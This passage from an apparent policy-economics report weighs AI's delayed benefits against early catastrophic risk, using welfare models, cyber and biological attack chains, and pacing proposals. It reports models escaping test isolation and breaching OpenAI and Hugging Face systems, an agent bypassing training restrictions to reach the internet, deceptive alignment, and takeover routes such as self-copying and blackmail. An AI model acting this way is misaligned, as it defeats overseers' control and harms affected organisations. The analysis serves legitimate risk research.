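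Free services deliver their gains with almost no lag. But a permanent 0.3% rise in consumption from them would justify a risk of only about one in 4,000 at γ = 2. If they became ten times as valuable, the justified risk would rise to about one in 450. Free services would have to improve enormously to make up for a long delay in the main boom.

Medicine could matter far more, and growth figures are a poor guide to when it improves. A treatment that gives a retired person ten more healthy years may barely change GDP. Conversable Economist suggests that such gains could matter more for well-being than AI's effect on growth. The model supports this. If AI halved death rates in ten years but never raised growth, the cutoff at γ = 2 would be 22%, provided the planner values longer lives as Jones's does. With a forty-year wait, it would be 14%.

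AI can shorten the search for a drug much more easily than it can shorten the trials. Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to design drugs, took about 18 months to identify a target for a lung disease and choose a molecule to act on it. Human trials began around the start of 2022, and the results of a trial with 71 patients appeared in 2025. A drug normally needs larger trials before doctors can prescribe it widely. For treatments meant to slow ageing, the obvious test is whether patients live longer, which can take decades to observe.

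Part of this delay is a choice. In 2020, regulators authorised Covid-19 vaccines less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome, because governments paid for factories in advance and companies ran stages of testing side by side. Researchers could also shorten trials of ageing treatments if they found a blood test that reliably predicted survival, but showing that a test does this may require following patients for years.

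A new technology can take much longer still to reach poor countries. Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. Newer technologies spread faster, which is encouraging for software that runs on a phone. But Comin and Mestieri (2018) found that although new technologies now reach poor countries sooner, the gap in how intensively rich and poor countries use them has widened. About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa still have no electricity at home, well over a century after Edison opened his power station.

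HIV treatment, one of the most important medical advances of the past few decades, also spread slowly. Effective drug combinations reached patients in rich countries in 1996. At the end of 2003, according to the World Health Organization, only about 400,000 people were taking them in low- and middle-income countries, where most people with HIV lived. Lower prices and foreign aid later brought the drugs to many millions. For those patients, waiting for others to pay for the treatment added more to the delay than the search for it did.

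## Whether danger comes with capability or with use

Factories, hospitals and poor countries take decades to absorb a new technology. If AI could cause a catastrophe only after people everywhere depended on it, the danger would also take decades to arrive, and the mismatch with the gains would largely disappear. With γ = 2 and a twenty-year lag, the risk cutoff is 2.3% if the danger comes at the start and 3.2% if it comes with the gains. New calculations from the same equations give 2.7% if half of the danger comes at each date. If AI also halves the death rate in year 20, the cutoff is 21% if the danger comes at the start and 28% if it comes with the gains.

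Some harms require wide use. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes a catastrophic loss of data. That accident cannot happen until most people have installed the agent. But if an AI can help design a virus, one user may be enough to cause harm.

### Capability without power

Narayanan and Kapoor trace AI's risks to its deployment, but they don't expect AI to stop improving. They write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they would hold the same view even if AI systems began to improve their own design, because many of the limits on those systems are external, such as what their owners allow them to control.

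In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, what a system can do, from power, the ability to change the world around it. A model may be able to run a company's finances, but it has no power over them until somebody gives it access to the accounts. On this view, people lose control of AI only if a capable system first becomes powerful and then acts against them. Much safety research tries to prevent the second step by giving AI good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first, using methods engineers already know. Engineers can limit a program's access to what its task requires, set up monitoring that alerts a person when it behaves oddly, and add a circuit breaker that stops it automatically.

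They also have evidence that organisations are slow to hand important decisions to AI. They examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One reason is that complex models fail in ways that are hard to foresee. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it predicted in those tests were ones doctors had already spotted.

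If organisations insist on a record of reliability, dangerous systems should fail while the stakes are low. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If it stole them, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They see the same pressure in self-driving cars, where Cruise lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo.

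This is a good argument that a careless machine won't gain power by accident. It is weaker for a model that behaves well in tests and badly afterwards, a problem researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and expect better AI to help people detect it. They may be right, but if a model can deceive its testers, a good record in minor jobs is not enough to show that it is safe. Their evidence also comes mostly from customers such as hospitals and courts, whereas a company that builds a model can use it without waiting for anyone else to trust it. And they leave military AI out of their analysis, although a government that fears losing a war may accept a system that a hospital would reject.

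### What they concede about misuse

The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) responded to the essay thirteen months after it appeared, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He called it one of the best pieces of writing about AI, then asked what would follow if it were wrong. He agreed that the economy looked normal so far, with average growth and American unemployment below 5%. He was much more worried about AI's risks, partly because new models have abilities that surprise even their developers.

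Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They accept that an attacker can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt AI. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. They had already said in the 2025 guide that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap, so a reader can accept one and reject the other. A reader who accepts only the economic argument would share Jones's position that the gains will come slowly but the danger may not.

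Kapoor and Narayanan would put most of the effort into defenses that don't depend on the model, because a model often cannot distinguish harmful uses from harmless ones. When someone requests a persuasive email, for example, the model cannot determine whether it is for marketing or fraud. Spam filters, safer browsers and staff training work against fraudulent emails whoever or whatever wrote them. Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that programs anyone could download have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Defenders had the advantage of full access to their own systems, and these programs became some of their main tools.

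But the same history began with a bad period, when the internet was young and fifteen-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan expect the arrival of AI to be rough too, with schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk. So even if defenders win in the end, the danger may be greatest at the start. In their reply, they give reasons to think society will recover from that period. Those reasons are enough for ordinary cybercrime, but they don't address a catastrophe that kills everyone.

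### An attack also has weak links

Jones argues that an attacker needs to break only one link in a chain of production, but the attack itself also depends on a chain of steps. To carry out a biological attack, someone has to choose or design a pathogen, obtain the materials, grow it with specialised equipment, keep it potent and release it where it will spread. Much of this takes practical skill that people learn in a laboratory and rarely write down. If AI improves only the design, the other steps still limit what the attacker can do, just as a company's other inputs limit what it can produce with free software.

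Made-up numbers show how much protection this gives. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of getting a working design, a 20% chance of obtaining the materials, a 20% chance of producing the pathogen and a 50% chance of releasing it effectively. The chance of success is

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2%

If AI makes the design certain, the attack's chance of success rises from 0.2% to 2%, so it would still fail 98% of the time. But easier design may also tempt more people to try. With fifty attempts at the new odds, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. A process can therefore be reliable enough for one of fifty attackers to succeed while still being too unreliable for a business, which needs it to work every day.

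Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to strengthen the later steps. Companies that make DNA could screen their orders, officials could track dangerous materials, and trusted experts could try to make a hazardous compound with AI's help to find gaps. In the made-up example, halving the chance of obtaining the materials would halve the attacker's chance of success, even with a perfect AI. These measures also work against attackers who use no AI. But they have to be in place before the capability spreads, and a government that is slow to adopt useful AI may be equally slow to check DNA orders.

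The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in February, found it hard to judge how far material obstacles still hold attackers back. It found that AI can give expert-level laboratory instructions, and that several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. If a model can look at a failed experiment and explain what went wrong, it may supply some of the practical skill that used to take years to acquire.

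An attack that killed millions of people would still fall far short of the extinction that the cutoffs refer to. To kill everyone, a pathogen would also have to reach isolated populations and get past every vaccine, quarantine and shelter. The early steps of an attack with an engineered virus could therefore become easy within a few years of the capability arriving, while these last steps remained extremely difficult.

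### Software attacks in 2026

A cyberattack involves finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it, getting into the right network, moving through it and doing damage that the owners cannot quickly repair. Jones's May 2026 slides mention Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview just after the claim that AI's harms can come quickly. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but released it only to selected partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to give the software industry time to prepare. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

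Mythos could carry out later steps of an attack as well as find flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, set it a simulated network intrusion of 32 steps that would take a human team an estimated twenty hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity*. It stalled in a separate test on operational technology, the computer systems that run industrial machinery. The Alliance thinks the model is strongest on software it has seen often, such as popular open-source code, and weakest on old or custom-built systems. Power stations and water works use many of those, so the ability to cause physical damage may take longer to arrive. That delay may not last, since no model before Mythos had completed the institute's 32 steps.

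Secrecy did not keep the capability in one company for long. On 1 September, less than five months after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI placed its model Astra in its "Critical" category for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model in this category can, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The two companies measure capability differently, so five months is only a rough estimate of the gap, but it is still very short compared with a benefit lag of twenty years, or even five years.

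The clearest record of what such an attack costs comes from a harmless case, an attack on HAWK. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving that a message or website is genuine. An international team that included researchers at Leiden designed it to withstand quantum computers, and it was a candidate to become an American standard. Experts had examined it for two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos, working with one researcher, found an attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

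Mythos found a symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK that nobody had exploited before. For the smallest version, this cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to break, but their keys would have to be twice as long to give the security the designers intended, and short keys were one of HAWK's attractions.

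Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026). Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) presents the result as a sign of AI's promise and a warning about how hard it is to make security last. Withdrawing HAWK was easy because no production software used it. If banks and browsers had been using it for ten years, replacing it could have taken years. The case shows that a small team can now find an attack that specialists had missed, but it doesn't show how quickly defenders could fix a system already in use.

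Another result in the same work suggests that defenders may fall behind because people are slow to check and act on what a model finds. Mythos took a week to improve the best attack on a weakened version of AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's data. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. Somebody who breaks into a computer learns at once that the method works, while its owners have to understand the flaw, write a repair, test it and persuade everyone to install it. Anthropic expects people to become the bottleneck in checking cryptography results, as they already are in dealing with ordinary software bugs. Giving defenders the same model does not remove that bottleneck.

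In October 2026 defenders had to work much faster. PHP is a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had found with the help of OpenAI and Google models (The Next Web, 2026, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*). News of the flaws had leaked early. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites (TechTarget, 2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*). Five days after the fixes, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK knew of no mass exploitation (2026, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed*).

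Five days from repair to attack is fast, but it was not unusual before AI. In December 2021, attackers exploited a flaw in Log4j, common software for recording events, on a large scale within days of its disclosure. In the PHP case, AI changed who found the flaws, and the finders were trying to get them repaired. The absence of mass attacks gives some support to Kapoor and Narayanan's view, but it has several possible explanations. Website owners may have installed the repairs in time, attackers may have found the flaws hard to use, or some attacks may have gone unnoticed.

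OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", in which AI gives defenders a real but possibly temporary advantage. The events of 2026 support the claim that the advantage is real better than they support any forecast of when it will end. They show that dangerous abilities can follow a new model within days or weeks, and that repairs can too. They don't show how likely a catastrophe is. Most of the flaws came from companies and researchers who wanted to publish them, so nobody knows how many attempts others made, and no attack came close to threatening human survival.

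### Loss of control inside a developer

The other route to an early catastrophe is a model escaping its developer's control, which could happen even if no attacker or customer ever used it. The model would have to act against its developer's intentions, get past the controls around it, reach computers the developer cannot switch off, avoid detection long enough to gain resources, and then acquire enough power that people could no longer stop it.

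Some of the early steps have happened. *Democratic governance* describes a test in which OpenAI reduced the safeguards on its models to measure their hacking ability. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems. They also broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it. The models thus breached an outside company in a test that involved no customers.

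In September 2026 a research model gained limited internet access during training. An agent had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In October it announced that it would end all internet access during frontier training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that a central system can now halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

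Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that running a model inside a company is already a kind of deployment, and that access controls are the defence they recommend. That would preserve the principle that risks come from deployment, but it wouldn't shorten the time between the danger and the gains. OpenAI now treats training as a period of risk. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run of this kind.

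These incidents are good evidence that containment can fail before release, but they provide little evidence of how often such a failure would lead to something worse. Escaping a test environment is far less serious than taking over the world, and an AI agent may break a rule simply because doing so helps with the task it was given. Neither case establishes that a model had lasting goals of its own or tried to gain power. OpenAI also responded by pausing for eleven days and tightening its controls.

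The last step is probably the slowest. Copies of a model on stolen or rented computers would still need people to supply electricity, repair machines and make new chips. An AI that killed everyone before it had robots to do that work would soon stop running. If it had any reason to keep itself running, it might have to wait until factories could operate without people, and the weak links that delay economic growth would delay that too. The distinction between capability and power supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument most strongly at this step.

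But people could lose the ability to prevent the catastrophe long before it happened. Suppose a model copied itself beyond anyone's reach next year and did nothing harmful until year 20. The welfare calculation would count the danger as late, but Kokotajlo's point of no return would come next year.

An AI might also acquire power without owning any factories, by blackmailing officials, paying people or working for a government that wanted its help. None of these methods requires the whole economy to adopt AI. The time they would take is much harder to estimate than the time needed to build robots, and there is no historical case to measure.

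### How long the danger lasts

The danger from an AI capability can peak when the capability first exists, stay the same for decades, or grow. Software flaws fit the first pattern if defenders fix them faster than new models find more. Biological danger may persist because nobody can repair the human body the way engineers repair a browser. Danger could grow if more people can use a dangerous model each year, or if companies hand over more of their operations to AI.

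Open-weight models affect which pattern is most likely. Once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download and run the model. The developer cannot then withdraw it, monitor its use or stop people from removing its safeguards. Kapoor and Narayanan think publicly available capabilities are at most a few months behind the best ones. If so, a restricted release such as that of Mythos only delays wide access.

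By itself, a short postponement barely changes the acceptable risk. With γ = 2 and gains in year 20, moving the whole danger from today to next year raises the acceptable risk by less than 0.05 percentage points. The restriction is worthwhile only if people use the time to reduce the danger, as Anthropic's partners did when they began repairing flaws. A few months may be enough to protect a browser that updates itself every night, but probably not a hospital with equipment from a manufacturer that no longer exists.

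The same model gives cutoffs for danger that arrives over a longer period. AI's delayed gain is worth 7.49 units of discounted welfare. Extinction would reduce welfare by 332 units if it happened today, 231 in year 20 and 157 in year 40. Dividing the gain by the average loss gives the following cutoffs.

| When the danger falls, with gains in year 20 | Largest acceptable total chance of extinction (γ = 2) |
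|---|---|
| All on the first day | 2.3% |
| Evenly over the first 5 years | 2.4% |
| Evenly over 40 years | 3.2% |
| Rising steadily from zero over 40 years | 3.6% |

The later patterns look safer in the table only because the table holds the total danger fixed. In practice, a hazard that lasts longer usually adds up to more. A hazard of 0.5% a year gives a total risk of 2.5% if it ends after five years, just above the planner's limit of 2.4%. If it lasts forty years, the total risk is 18%, while the limit rises only to 3.2%. How long the danger lasts therefore matters far more than whether it starts now or in a few years.

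If the hazard never ended, the planner would accept only 0.044% a year, compared with 0.10% if the gains came immediately. At that lower rate, the risk would take about fifty years to add up to the 2.3% that the planner would accept on a single day. The lag reduces the acceptable hazard by a little over half whether the danger is confined to one day or permanent, even though much of a permanent danger comes after the boom has begun.

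The timing argument is clearest when the danger peaks early, because people face nearly all of it before they receive the main gains. An early peak also gives defenders a definite period to prepare for. If the danger keeps growing, the timing argument is weaker, because more of the danger comes after people have started to benefit and can afford better protection. But the case for the technology itself may be worse, since the total risk can become very large.

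Trying to keep a capability secret could also turn a gradual danger into a sudden one. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that if governments rely on restricting AI, a single discovery that made powerful models cheap to train could make them available to many people at once. A society that had already begun screening DNA orders and protecting its power grid would then have much less to fear than one that had relied on the restrictions.

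## Whether waiting makes AI safer

A risk cutoff compares adopting AI now with never adopting it, but governments and companies more often choose between this year and next. The right answer to one choice can be the opposite of the right answer to the other. Suppose that γ = 2, the benefit lag is twenty years, and AI carries a 4% risk of extinction that nobody can reduce. The cutoff is then 2.3%, so the planner in Jones's model would prefer that nobody ever adopt AI. But if somebody is certain to adopt it this year or next, the planner prefers this year, because waiting only postpones the gains. At that level of risk, a delay is worthwhile only if it makes AI safer.

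### The price of a year

Even if AI spreads slowly through the economy, reaching the capability a year later delays every later gain by a year, as long as the lag between capability and gains is fixed. The figures below are this report's own calculations from Jones's richer model.

At γ = 2 with no lag, AI adds 16.67 units of discounted welfare, where one unit is worth about a year of today's consumption. Waiting a year reduces this by 0.65 units. With a twenty-year lag the gain is 7.49 units, and waiting a year reduces it by 0.29.

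The delay also has two possible benefits. If the catastrophe was going to happen, people get one more year first, which is worth a little over 6 units. At a 2% risk, the expected value of that year is about 0.13 units. Delay may also reduce the risk itself, and each percentage point of reduction is worth about 3.3 units. With no lag, waiting is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the risk by at least (0.65 − 0.13)/3.3, or about 0.16 percentage points. With a twenty-year lag, a cut of 0.05 points is enough.

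| Planner | Fall in a 2% risk that justifies a year's wait, no lag | The same, 20-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (log) | 0.70 points | 0.52 points |
| γ = 2 | 0.16 points | 0.05 points |
| γ = 3 | 0.07 points | None needed |
| γ = 2, and AI also halves the death rate | 0.62 points | 0.42 points |

Whether AI lengthens lives affects the decision to wait more than the lag does. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, as in several of Bostrom's examples, waiting a year lowers a 2% risk by 0.2 percentage points. That justifies waiting if γ = 2 and AI only raises consumption, but not if AI also halves the death rate. With a twenty-year lag, the planner would wait until the risk fell to about 3.8% if AI also halved the death rate, compared with 0.8% if it only raised consumption.

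At high levels of risk, the planner would wait even if waiting left the risk unchanged, because one more safe year is worth more than the gains it postpones. At γ = 2, counting only consumption, this is true when the risk is above about 10% with no lag, or 4.7% with a twenty-year lag. Never adopting AI would be better still at those levels, so only someone who expects adoption to happen anyway has this reason to wait.

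How much waiting must reduce the risk to be worthwhile also depends on what causes the lag. If hospitals and power grids won't be ready until 2047 whatever happens in the laboratories, getting the capability a year later doesn't delay the gains. If half of the delay passed through to the gains, the required reduction in a 2% risk would drop from 0.05 percentage points to under 0.01. The required reduction is larger if AI would eventually protect people from other catastrophes. If those have a 0.1% chance of happening each year, and AI would remove that risk twenty years after adoption, the required reduction rises from 0.05 points to about 0.12.

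### What a year of safety research might buy

All of these thresholds are small. A year of waiting would meet them only if safety research removes enough danger, and nobody has measured how much it removes. Gan asks what a regulator can promise without knowing this.

The numbers in Gan's scenario come from an illustrative example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the example, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to beating top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the chance of an irreversible AI takeover in that period is 75%. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance would fall to about 40%. The group says it is highly uncertain how fast AI will improve and how hard it will be to make safe.

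Gan's model has a laboratory that divides its computing power, or compute, between three uses. At full speed, half goes to making AI more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. Total compute doubles every six months. The monthly hazard is

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S)

where F is the capability of the best model and Ḟ is the speed at which it improves. The first term in the brackets is state hazard and the second is step hazard. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves both hazards for every later model.

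Gan estimates how fast S grows by assuming that the fall from 75% to 40% comes from a twelve-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual rate. This implies that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. That figure is derived from a forecaster's judgement, and the results below depend on it.

The regulator in the model promises that the hazard will never exceed about 5% a month across three leading companies, and that no level of capability will arrive more than a year late. The final model is the hardest to make safe enough. Without any safety knowledge, its state hazard would be about 57 times the limit, so researchers have to halve it almost six times. Even with all of the laboratory's compute, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes about 17 months. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted year of delay.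 If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can keep both promises.

Gan proposes a policy called learn-then-replay. For the first year, the laboratory uses all its compute for safety research. By then its compute has quadrupled, so it can repeat the original path of development with an eighth of its compute instead of half. It uses the rest for safety research until month 30. This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the total risk is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the original scenario. If safety research is as productive as assumed, the risk is 2%.

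Customers lose 13% of their five-year value under this policy because they get no service for the whole 30 months. If the regulator can be confident that safety research is as productive as assumed, the laboratory can follow a milder version, learning for 7.5 months and then giving customers 39% of its compute. Customers then lose 4.1% of their five-year value, and a risk of 8% remains.

These percentages understate the loss from delay if the main gains come decades later. In Gan's model, after month 30, services return to the level they would have reached without the delay. If benefits instead arrived after a fixed lag, a year's delay would still be postponing cures and higher incomes in the 2040s, long after the five-year window closes. Gan also doesn't weight the services by the chance that customers survive to use them.

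Gan's scenario can be roughly compared with Jones's model if the danger is assumed to be smaller than 75%. Suppose the full-speed risk is 5%, near the low end of researchers' estimates, and a twelve-month pause removes the same share of the hazard as in Gan's scenario. The risk then falls to 1.9%. At γ = 2 with a twenty-year lag, a fall of only 0.36 percentage points would justify the wait for a planner who expects AI to halve the death rate. By this calculation, the pause would be worthwhile even if safety research were about a tenth as productive as Gan assumes.

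This is good support for waiting unless safety research achieves almost nothing, which could happen if methods that work on today's models stop working on stronger ones. Gan finds that slowing down can then increase the risk. Limiting capability research to 7.7% of compute stretches the 18 months to 30 and raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer with each dangerous model. Making companies do their research with models from 21 months earlier raises the risk by 16.8 points, because that rule slows progress most when the models are most dangerous.

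A year's pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything, because the first model is not very dangerous and the laboratory resumes with more compute, which gets it through the dangerous levels faster. But the faster progress after the pause could add danger if step hazard rises more than proportionally with speed, as in the racing case that Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider.

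The best time to pause depends on how well early lessons carry over to later models. Gan finds that if they carry over fully, a year's pause should come at the start, when it cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late, when AI can help with the safety research, and Bostrom's planners likewise do most of their waiting once the system exists. Gan also tests a case in which safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge goes out of date. The best start then moves to about the ninth month, but pausing then lowers the final risk by only three percentage points more than pausing immediately. Pausing too late is a bigger mistake, because in the original scenario, with safety research at its usual rate, a pause that starts after about month 16 raises the risk. By then a very dangerous model already exists, and little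 development remains in which the new knowledge could reduce risk.

### Finding out how dangerous AI is

Society can also learn over time how dangerous a technology is, even if nobody makes it safer. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a new technology that might cause a disaster and that some industries could not abandon afterwards. They find that society should adopt it slowly at first, then faster as evidence of safety accumulates. If the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's productivity, it can be best to adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly.

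The case for waiting is stronger when a technology cannot be withdrawn once it is in use. Suppose such a technology is worth 1 a year if it is safe and −3 a year if it is harmful, and there is a 20% chance that it is harmful. Adopting it everywhere now is worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 a year on average. If a year of waiting would reveal whether it is safe, waiting is much better, because society gives up 0.2 in the first year and can then adopt the technology only if it is safe, which is worth 0.8 a year on average.

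People may be able to learn about the harm only by using the technology. Joshua Gans (2025), in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that this usually favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it. In the example, society would use the technology for a year, gain 0.2 on average and then keep it only if it turned out to be safe. Waiting would give up the 0.2 without showing whether the technology is safe.

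Gans's argument is convincing for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, because doctors can notice the mistakes and stop using it. It cannot apply directly to extinction, which nobody can reverse or learn from. Smaller failures can still give warning of a larger one, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. But using a model is a reasonable way to learn about the larger danger only if the model is too weak, or too well contained, to cause it.

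*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns in both ways, from scaling up a technology and from the passage of time. The company decides how far to scale up and cannot scale back down. It may know more than the regulator, and it takes too much risk because it does not bear all of the harm or because it receives an outsized share of the gains.

The regulator doesn't know how the company learns or how far its interests differ from society's, so Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule with the best worst-case result. They prove that this rule is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale that the regulator raises faster or more slowly as evidence comes in. Below the cap, the company faces no penalty and chooses the scale itself. If it stays below the cap, it has presumably learned something that makes caution worthwhile. Society has even more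 reason to be cautious, so it benefits too.

The regulator also has no reason to abandon the limit later. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, when the number of possible scales is finite, no other rule both gives the same worst-case guarantee and meets this condition. The result also holds if waiting gives people time to reduce the harm, for example through safety research or new laws.

The regulator's choice of what to limit should depend on the danger. A cap on the number of customers would guard against an accident that requires an AI agent on almost every device. It wouldn't stop a model from escaping during training, which would require a cap on training. The proof also assumes that the company obeys and that the regulator controls how fast the technology advances, but a company in another country may be advancing it too.

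### Rivals and growing compute

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls for slower progress. He thinks delay made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying them could not have taught researchers much about those dangers. Today's models do show such behaviour. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if people used the time to make them safe.

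Amodei sees urgency because AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer of 2026 and because the attack on Hugging Face showed how badly a group of AI agents could behave. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But he also expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, which makes delay more harmful. With a ten-year lag, γ = 2 and a halved death rate, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers a 2% risk by at least 0.51 percentage points.

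His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), argues that developers and governments can change the chance of an AI disaster, so building AI is not like rolling dice with fixed odds. It rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead of China. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and methods. A slowdown in the United States would therefore slow China too. Rushing might not preserve the lead, because American companies cannot yet protect their models from theft by a foreign government.

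Even a modest chance of losing the lead can cancel the benefit of waiting. Suppose a year's delay would lower the leader's risk from 5% to 3%, but a rival who overtook the leader would launch an AI with a 10% risk. Ignoring the loss from delayed gains, waiting is worthwhile if the chance of being overtaken is below 29%, since the total risk then falls. For a planner with γ = 2 and a twenty-year lag who also expects longer lives, waiting is worthwhile only if that chance is below about 23%.

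A rule that makes the leading country safer can raise the risk for the world if the follower keeps racing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a follower that starts six months behind and gets about 81% of its initial progress from the leader. In this case, a monthly limit on risk and a rule against using the newest models for research both have this effect. They slow the leader most near the end, which lets the follower catch up when AI is most dangerous. A limit on how companies divide their compute spreads the delay more evenly.

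An agreement between the two countries would remove the reason to race, but growing compute makes it harder to keep. At the start of a pause, a follower that secretly resumed work would need twelve months to catch up. After two years it would need less than six, because it would have far more compute, so the other country would have less time to discover the cheating and respond. In Gan's example, voluntary cooperation lasts about 19 months. It lasts 25.5 months if both countries commit to safety research and can verify each other's work, and nearly 32 if monitoring costs half as much. The AI Futures Project's plan for an agreement includes a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040.

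These durations come from assumed costs and benefits, so they are not forecasts. But the problem they illustrate is real, and it suggests that an agreement should limit the growth of compute as well as its use. Limiting compute growth would also make a sudden advance less likely when the agreement ended.

Competition inside the United States leaves even less room to pause. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to be less than a month ahead of other companies when it most needs to pause. One company acting alone could then gain very little time. However, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down.

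Anthropic has taken some small steps alone. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had postponed a training run. The delay is at least six weeks, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future AI more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

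The mathematician Olle Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that AI might need only six more generations to reach a critical level. Even if all capability research stopped during six 14-day waits, or 84 days in total, safety research at Gan's assumed productivity would remove only about a fifth of the later hazard. With six waits of 60 to 90 days, it would remove between 64% and 78%. The real effect would be smaller in both cases, because people and older models could keep improving AI during the waits.

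Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, particularly while Anthropic is ahead. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX welcomed Amodei's first essay. That gives some support to Jones's view that the laboratories would slow down if each could verify that the others were doing the same.

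### Reducing danger without losing time

Some ways of making AI safer need no delay. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while building their ability to regulate well later. They think some policies can reduce risk without noticeably slowing innovation.

The most obvious option is to spend more on safety. Jones compares AI with Covid-19, when the United States in effect gave up 4% of GDP to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per head. Spread over twenty years, that would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year, even if we gave no weight to future generations.

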